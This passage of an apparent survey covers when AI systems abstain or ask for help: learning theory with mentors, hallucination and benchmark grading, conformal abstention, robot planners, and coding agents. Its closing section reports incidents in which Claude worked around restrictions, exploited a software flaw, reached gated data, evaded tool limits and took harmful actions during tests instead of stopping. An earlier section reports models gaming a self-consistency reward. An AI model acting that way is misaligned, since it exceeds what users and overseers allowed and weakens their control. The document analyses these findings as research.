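| Rate of convergence | None | Yes | Yes |

Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a model of how the world works. But it can't plan to do better than its mentor, because it learns only what the mentor does, not what rewards follow. Kosoy's agent can learn the best policy from a mentor who follows that policy only occasionally.

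The agent is no easier to run than the Bayesian ones. For the one-dimensional example with a million steps and a class of VC dimension 10, the original Hedge algorithm's list of policies could contain 10⁵⁶ entries, and the agent would have to update every policy's weight after each random query. Plaut and colleagues say their later algorithm isn't ready for practical use either. They mention known techniques for avoiding such lists, and suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of queries.

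### Learning without a mentor

There may be too many AI systems for people to supervise each one, and help may arrive too late. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can abstain but has nobody to ask. It already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each input, it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees the result only if it commits.

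The inputs are independent draws from one distribution. An input's distance from the origin, the point where all coordinates are 0, measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing at the origin has a positive expected reward. The expected reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so an agent can estimate how bad committing on an untested input might be. Regret compares the agent with one that always makes the better choice.

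One theorem shows why the agent needs caution. Suppose the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Then there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they start by trying every action once.

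The other theorem concerns inputs that are all far from the origin. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, every input is 1,000 units from the origin, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that never commits misses a total reward of 1,000 in the first case, but committing even once to find out loses 999 in the second. No algorithm can keep its regret low in both cases, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent must abstain every time.

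Their algorithm explores only within a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until its results there show with high confidence that committing is harmful, after which it always abstains in that cube. For T = 1,000,000 steps in one dimension, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction, and each interval is 0.01 wide. With L = 1, no commit in the region has an expected loss greater than about 14. The agent can therefore tolerate some bad commits there, while a commit far outside could cancel the gains of the whole run.

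Earlier methods with a safe fallback usually assume that the harm at each step has a known limit and that the fallback more than meets the safety requirement. Liaw and Plaut's method needs neither assumption, but their agent must be given L and the amount of noise in the rewards.

The bound on regret is on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(an input lies outside the trusted region),

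where σ² measures the noise. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than T, but the logarithms make it weak for realistic run lengths. In one dimension with L + σ² = 1, and ignoring constants, the first term alone is above T until about 25 million steps. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so before that point the theorem doesn't show that learning is worthwhile.

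The algorithm did much better than this in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and runs of up to 500,000 steps. Liaw and Plaut drew the inputs from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|, which is positive only within one unit of the origin. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard method that explores without regard to distance.

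When committing always earned a reward of 1, both learning algorithms did well. When the reward was 1 − |x| and the inputs were normally distributed, Lipschitz UCB1 still did well because extreme inputs were too rare to matter. With Cauchy inputs it did very badly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. At 500,000 steps, about 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region, and the cautious algorithm gives up any reward it could have earned on them. Liaw and Plaut present these simulations as illustrations, not rigorous tests.

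Their model is less strict about irreparable errors than the models with a mentor. It treats a loss of 10,000 as ruinous in a run of 10,000 steps but negligible in a run of a billion, whereas a patient's death is just as serious in a longer run. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, but a self-driving car in fast traffic can't safely do nothing.

### Who supplies the distance measure?

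All three papers assume a measure of distance that reflects how alike situations are in the ways that matter. In the X-ray example, millimetres work only if risk changes gradually with size. If the danger jumps for any spot over 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar, even though their sizes are close. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place these two spots far apart. But someone would have reason to choose that encoding only if they already knew about the jump, and then they would hardly need the mentor's advice on it.

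They also point out that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, only how far the current state is from the nearest relevant precedent. An out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is, could estimate this, as long as its distances match those in some suitable encoding.

A designer could satisfy the local generalization assumption with an encoding that places every two situations far apart, but the agent would then find nothing familiar and ask about everything. Less extreme changes cause a similar problem. Stretching all distances by a factor of ten divides L by ten, but covering the space at the same permitted distance then takes up to 10ⁿ times as many precedents. A good distance measure has to separate situations that call for different actions while keeping the rest close enough for old answers to be useful.

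Raw data can't replace such a measure. If the agent treated a 1,000-pixel image as a point in 1,000 dimensions, the first paper's formula would have it query the mentor on 99.7% of a million steps. A practical system would have to compress each image into a few numbers, probably with a neural network. A network trained on one scanner's images might discard the differences that make another scanner's images misleading. The agent would then treat a scan it doesn't understand as similar to earlier ones and wouldn't ask for help.

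The proofs don't cover such failures because they assume the agent computes every distance perfectly. In the first paper's one-dimensional example, the distance test triggers on the order of 10,000 queries in a million steps. A detector that missed one in 1,000 of these unfamiliar situations would leave the agent to act alone about ten times, with no limit on the harm if it chose wrongly. Plaut and colleagues call perfect detection a major open problem and suggest that future work should model detectors that make mistakes.

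## Language models that decline to answer

Nobody can list the rules a language model might have learned, so no algorithm can check whether all the rules that fit the training data agree on an answer. Wrong answers are also harder to define because the model writes free text. If someone asks for a European capital, "Paris" and "London" are equally good, and the model can put either into a short reply or a long one. To decide when a model should abstain, developers need some other measure of how likely its answer is to be right.

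One possible measure of confidence is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. This works best for short answers, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 95%, a correct one-token answer scores 95%, but a correct 50-token answer scores about 8%. Another measure is how many replies agree when the model is asked the same question several times. A program then has to judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a second model to check whether each sampled reply implies the chosen one. But measuring agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

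Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "yes". Finally, they can examine its internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models' internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models still often answered the unsolvable ones.

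### Why training and grading reward guessing

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and persist because later training and testing reward guessing.

The first part of the argument compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task by calling a statement valid if it assigns the statement a high enough probability. If the model can't separate valid statements from errors in this way, it must give substantial probability to errors, so it will sometimes write them. Roughly, its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging an even mixture of valid statements and errors.

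Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter one that was not in that data. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. For 100 million training examples, the exact theorem gives a minimum of 18%, with 99% probability. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

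OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text poorly, so developers have to teach abstention after pretraining.

Most tests discourage language models from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers to 60 questions and 30% sure of its answers to 40 others. If it answers everything, it gets 54 + 12 = 66 right on average. If it abstains on the 40 doubtful questions, it gets only 54 right on average and looks like a worse model.

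Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. With a penalty of 3, the model in the example scores 66 − 3 × 34 = −36 if it answers everything and 54 − 3 × 6 = 36 if it abstains on the doubtful questions.

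### Do models follow a stated threshold?

This calculation shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but a real model might ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, every version scored below zero, so each would have done better to abstain every time.

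Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A test that measured only abstention might still count the added line as a success. Some versions made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, for example by abstaining at a low threshold and answering the same question at a higher one.

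The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own accuracy. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this result, since the models only had to compare the probability with the threshold.

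Larger models answer more often. Moon cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. In another study Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Developers can also take the decision away from the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert its reply into a probability, and had ordinary software compare that probability with t. With this method, coverage can't rise as t rises. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at t = 0.75.

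### Questions that have no answer

Even perfect knowledge of the facts wouldn't tell a model how much prednisone to give a dog if the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to introduce a test of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It covers six situations in which a model should abstain:

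- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of some mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human judgments 88% of the time.

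One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer ranged from nearly 100% on a dataset of questions widely recognized as unanswerable to almost zero on a medical dataset. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters hardly improved its abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers to answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it. They sometimes expressed doubt in their chains of thought but not in their final answers. Giving one model more tokens for reasoning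 raised its accuracy and either reduced its abstention or left it unchanged, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training, gives some support to the argument about grading. Training on example replies and on human preferences generally increased abstention, except when the context lacked a detail. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such clear-cut rewards may teach models to answer definitively, but they didn't test this directly. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

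### Measurements from 2026

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer ones show some of the same weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models on 6,069 pictures paired with instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an object missing from the picture, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. Among the GPT-5.4 models, size made little difference, and more reasoning again reduced abstention.

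Some models now abstain too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) measured how often small open models answered when they should have abstained and abstained when they should have answered. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, these rates were 92% and 6%, so a model can greatly reduce one mistake while making the other only slightly more often. However, Qwen3.5-9B answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly.

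The strongest models can score well overall even if they guess often. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge whose main index scores wrong answers lower than abstentions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on this index because it answered more questions correctly, but it came only 15th on a measure of how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

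Anthropic's tests use a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that this model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

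A net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5, so it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, while another gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The first has the higher net score, 50 against 40. If each wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the second scores higher, 30 against 10. A model that scores well for general use may therefore be a poor choice for medical questions, where wrong answers can do more harm.

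### Training models to judge their own limits

One way to improve abstention is to reward a model for consistent judgments about what it can do. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, used this method with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each round of training, the model does the following:

1. It invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It judges each task eight more times.
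3. It receives a reward equal to the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If seven of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.875.

No person labels the tasks. Kale and Dhami tested whether the model judged its own tasks consistently, and they also tested it on SelfAware, an existing set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The F1 score for SelfAware combines the share of relevant questions a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are right.

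| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after 30 rounds | SelfAware F1 before | SelfAware F1 after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The accuracy gain of up to 28% reported in the abstract is relative to Llama's low starting point and corresponds to 9.4 percentage points. Progress had nearly stopped by the last rounds.

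The reward measures agreement rather than correctness, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum. During training, the models began to exploit the reward by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, so Kale and Dhami filtered out tasks that were repetitive or incoherent or that contained certain telltale words. The SelfAware results are better evidence that the models learned something real, because that test's answers don't depend on the models' own opinions.

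Training with correct answers also has problems. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. The model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still differed too often from the rule used to train it.

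### Conformal abstention

Training offers no limit on how often a model will be wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, obtain one by leaving the model unchanged and applying conformal risk control to its answers. They need n calibration questions with known answers and a limit α on the error rate. One version of the method works as follows:

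1. For each calibration question, the model gives its most likely answer and ten more, chosen with some randomness.
2. The model compares the first answer with each of the others and counts how many have the same meaning. This number is the confidence score.
3. A program finds the lowest cut-off for which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where abstentions don't count as wrong.
4. For a new question, the system repeats the first two steps. It gives the first answer if the score reaches the cut-off and abstains otherwise.

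If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the new question is at most α. With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the cut-off may allow up to 49 wrong answers. If the model answers 700 of those questions and gets 49 wrong, its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 7%. This can exceed α because the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer.

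As with SGR, a poor confidence score reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time to 50 of the calibration questions, only a system that always abstained could meet the 5% limit.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. On questions that often led to long answers, with α = 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of the questions wrong and abstained on 11%. When they used the probability of the text as the score, it answered 8.4% wrong and abstained on 22%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores worked about equally well.

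Open-ended answers add another source of error, because a program has to decide whether each long answer matches the correct one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of these decisions by hand and adjusted the program until it accepted only four wrong answers. They could then show that the true error rate should be at most five percentage points above the measured one, a margin as large as a 5% error target.

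In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. They adjust the model's confidence using information from its internal representations. In their experiments, 75% of the answers it gave were correct.

### Which guarantees carry over

Conformal risk control and SGR apply to language models because they treat the model as a fixed black box. They need only a confidence score and labelled questions, so the size of the network doesn't matter. SGR also bounds the selective risk, which is closer to what a user who receives an answer wants to know. KWIK learning and perfect selective classification need a version space, and the Bayesian agents need a posterior, but nobody can compute either for a large language model. Agreement among sampled answers resembles agreement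 among surviving hypotheses, but the samples all come from one trained network and may all be wrong.

The guarantees that do apply are easily lost in normal use. A developer who updates the model or changes its instructions has to recalibrate the cut-off. In a conversation, the user's next question depends on the last reply, so the questions may not be exchangeable with a fixed calibration set. The calibration questions must also include unanswerable ones about as often as users ask them. If the cut-off is calibrated only on trivia questions with known answers, the guarantee does not cover questions such as what dose to give a dog of unknown weight.

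## Agents that ask for help in practice

A language model that controls a robot or edits software can do damage with a wrong guess. Conformal methods also work for such agents, and an early robot project shows how many questions the agent has to ask when it uses them.

### Robots that ask which plan to follow

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal. At each step, KnowNo does the following:

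1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the program reads off the probability of each one. Every choice is a single token, so long plans are at no disadvantage.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

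If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, it heats the plastic bowl without asking.

The cut-off is set using 400 calibration scenarios in which the correct option is known. For a success target of 85%, it is set so that the correct option reaches it in about 357 of them. This is more than 340, which is 85% of 400, because the guarantee has to hold with 99% probability even though the chosen scenarios may be unrepresentative by chance. If new scenarios come from the same distribution and the person always answers correctly, the robot follows the right plan in at least 85% of them.

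The other 15% can include two kinds of failure. In one, the program discards the correct option but keeps several wrong ones, so the robot asks for help and the person stops it. In the other, the program keeps only a wrong option, and the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits only the combined rate of the two.

In a longer task, each step depends on what the robot did before, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. If that probability passes the cut-off, the correct option passes at every step, and the robot stays on the correct path.

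KnowNo was tested on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and the other worked in an office kitchen.

| Test | Success target | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
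| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robots met their targets for correct plans, but they asked for help in most tasks. Some of these questions were unavoidable because the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. In the kitchen, the robot also failed some tasks despite having the right plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot has a correct description of the scene and can carry out the actions it chooses.

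An agent with a worse language model asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to prefer options D and E to A and B. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans but asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks.

These models are long outdated, but newer ones still need such a procedure. The frontier models tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* rarely abstained when an instruction could refer to several objects.

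### Game-playing agents with a mentor

KnowNo needs calibration scenarios like those it will meet later. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent whose environment changed after training. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels the coin was somewhere else, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

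A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor. At each step, the first agent either chose an action itself or let the mentor choose. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared their success rates when they asked for help equally often.

- **Uncertainty about the action:** The agent asked when, for example, its most likely action had a low probability. All five versions of this trigger did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.
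- **Novelty:** A separate network measured how far each game image was from those seen in training. This worked slightly better than action uncertainty on the raw images, and clearly better on the agent's internal features.
- **Chance:** The agent asked with a fixed probability at every step. This did much better than action uncertainty and about as well as novelty detection, probably because it brought in the mentor early in the level.

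Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the test levels, with access to the mentor, to find out how much better a trigger could be. Both did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The one that used the game image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, which used the first agent's internal features, did not respond to the coin but asked for help near ledges, where the coin often was.

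This suggests that the agent's internal features didn't represent the coin at all, because running to the right had always been enough. A novelty detector that uses these features can't detect that the coin has moved. The distance-based theorems assume that the agent measures every relevant distance correctly, which rules out this problem.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. For each step of help, they also deducted a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step. If the mentor earned 10 points in 100 steps and α was 0.5, the agent lost 0.05 points for each step of help, so an agent that left the whole task to the mentor would keep 5 of the 10 points. Each method's score summarized its results over a range of α values.

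The agents never encountered the mentor or the test environment during training, so Danesh and colleagues chose cut-offs by simulating the test on the training tasks. A half-trained copy of the agent stood in for the agent, and the fully trained agent stood in for the mentor. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers left out environments where the simulation didn't resemble the test closely enough, so the results may overstate how well this tuning works.

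No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Action uncertainty clearly beat novelty detection in 10 environments but did worse in the earlier CoinRun study, so neither trigger is reliably better.

The researchers also replaced parts of each method with ideal versions. Choosing the cut-off with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most of the 19 environments. Replacing the simple cut-off rule with a neural network trained on the test environment and the mentor brought large improvements in 10 of them. The main weakness was therefore the rule for deciding when to ask, because a single cut-off on one score is too simple.

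Developers can train a more flexible trigger if they know the correct actions. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models attempt each step of simulated household tasks and marked the steps that they got wrong even after a second try. They then trained the models to look up stored advice at such steps. There was no mentor, but deciding when to look up advice is similar to deciding when to ask for help. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the advice for 15% of its actions and completed 84% of the tasks. The best comparable methods completed about 78%, whether they used advice for every action or for none. Because this training requires a known correct action at each step, it doesn't directly prepare an agent for situations that nobody foresaw.

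### Coding agents that can ask a person

Language-model agents can ask about anything in plain words. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether they ask the right questions. They added three to five obstacles to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Each obstacle was a missing but necessary value, an instruction with several reasonable meanings, or a contradiction between two instructions. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without defining "quick".

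The agents could send questions to a simulated person. If a question concerned one of the obstacles, the simulated person gave the information needed to resolve that obstacle, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if at least one model usually solved it when given all the information and models almost never solved it without asking. An agent that guessed would therefore nearly always fail. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

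| Task and model | Solved with all the information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Obstacles resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
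| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

An agent has to resolve every obstacle to solve a task, so missing even a moderate share of them can greatly reduce its success rate. If it independently resolved each of four obstacles with a probability of 61%, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts.

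The GPT models asked few questions and started work without noticing what was missing. Gemini found more of the obstacles in the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad or poorly targeted. Claude did best on the database tasks, but only about a quarter of its questions in the programming tasks were relevant.

Agents discover many obstacles only once they start working. When Claude could read the database tasks but couldn't look at the databases, the share of obstacles it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked questions only at the start would therefore miss most of these obstacles.

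All four models are now several generations or months behind the best ones, and newer models may do better. Training also seems to improve this ability. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied a simpler decision, in which a model either acts or passes the case to a person. It varied how accurate the model could expect to be and estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting. This threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between a small and a large version of Qwen3.5. A company that replaces one model with another from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how often its system asks for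 help.

A designer can instead calculate the threshold. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. The paper proves a bound on regret that depends on how well calibrated this estimate is. In simulations, the method worked and failed as predicted, with failures when calibration was poor. It is not yet known whether the probabilities that current language models assign to their tokens are calibrated well enough for this method.

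### The burden of too many questions

An agent could find every obstacle by asking about everything, but then the person might as well do the work. HiL-Bench therefore scores agents by combining two shares, the share of obstacles resolved (recall) and the share of questions that were relevant (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five obstacles would have a recall of 80%, a precision of 8%, and a score of 14.5%. By the same measure, Claude scored 57.5% on the database tasks and 29.9% on the programming tasks, where it asked about five questions per task to resolve between one and two obstacles.

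Other benchmarks also discourage unnecessary questions. *ClarEval* (2026) penalizes redundant questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has a coding agent play a freelancer who questions a simulated client, and instructs the agent not to start with a generic questionnaire or ask repeatedly about things the client has already settled.

Even a relevant question is useless if the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies what makes a question answerable and which missing information most affects a coding agent's success. The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the answer, while a real user may not have thought about the issue or may not understand the question.

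The burden also depends on what the agent interrupts. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can be much more of a burden if the person first has to read an hour of the agent's work. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty for each step of help leaves out such differences.

### Asking and stopping in everyday use

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the study covers how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

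By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Users may also have tired of approving actions, in which case requiring an agent to ask constantly could lead people to turn the questions off.

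Claude Code also stopped of its own accord. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A sample of 500,000 completed turns showed the most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
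| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

One would expect an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty to ask more questions on harder tasks. But the figures don't show whether Claude stopped to ask at the right moments. An agent could ask twice as often on hard tasks and still miss most of the obstacles, as the models in HiL-Bench did. Claude also classified the sessions itself, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

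Another part of the study examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and Anthropic considers this kind of estimate an upper bound. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, where a person might be needed most. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible, though some may have been part of tests and had no real consequences.

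### When an agent doesn't stop

The theorems about mentors assume that someone is always available and gives safe advice, and the experiments mostly do too. The mentor in CoinRun had trained on the test levels, and KnowNo's guarantee requires a person who always answers correctly. In practice, many agents act with nobody watching, and a person who does answer may be tired or misled by the request itself, like the clinicians who missed more treatments after an AI system deferred to them.

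The theorems also assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In CoinRun, the agent lacked the necessary information because its internal features left out the coin. Sometimes an agent has the information but draws the wrong conclusion, and a better novelty detector wouldn't help if the agent dismissed its warning. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude had acted on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that its surroundings were real, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task.

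A mathematical agent always asks when its rule requires it, because the query is a step in the algorithm, but a language-model agent has to choose to ask, and it may have learned to value finishing the task more than asking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, or evaded the limits of one of its own tools. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

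A request for payment or a token is a much clearer signal to ask for help than a coin in an unusual place, because the agent doesn't need to measure novelty to recognize that someone else should decide whether it may continue. In Claude Code, 12% of Claude's stops were requests for missing credentials or access, so it can respond to such signals. The October cases are individual incidents and don't show how often Claude bypasses a restriction instead of asking.

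One possible cause is that developers usually test agents on whether they finish a task. Trinh and colleagues point out that on most benchmarks, an agent that happens to guess missing information correctly gets the same score as one that asks for it. This resembles the argument that language models hallucinate because guessing improves their test scores, but the October incidents alone can't establish that training caused the behavior.

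Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Even so, the company didn't rely on Claude to stop and ask in future. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.
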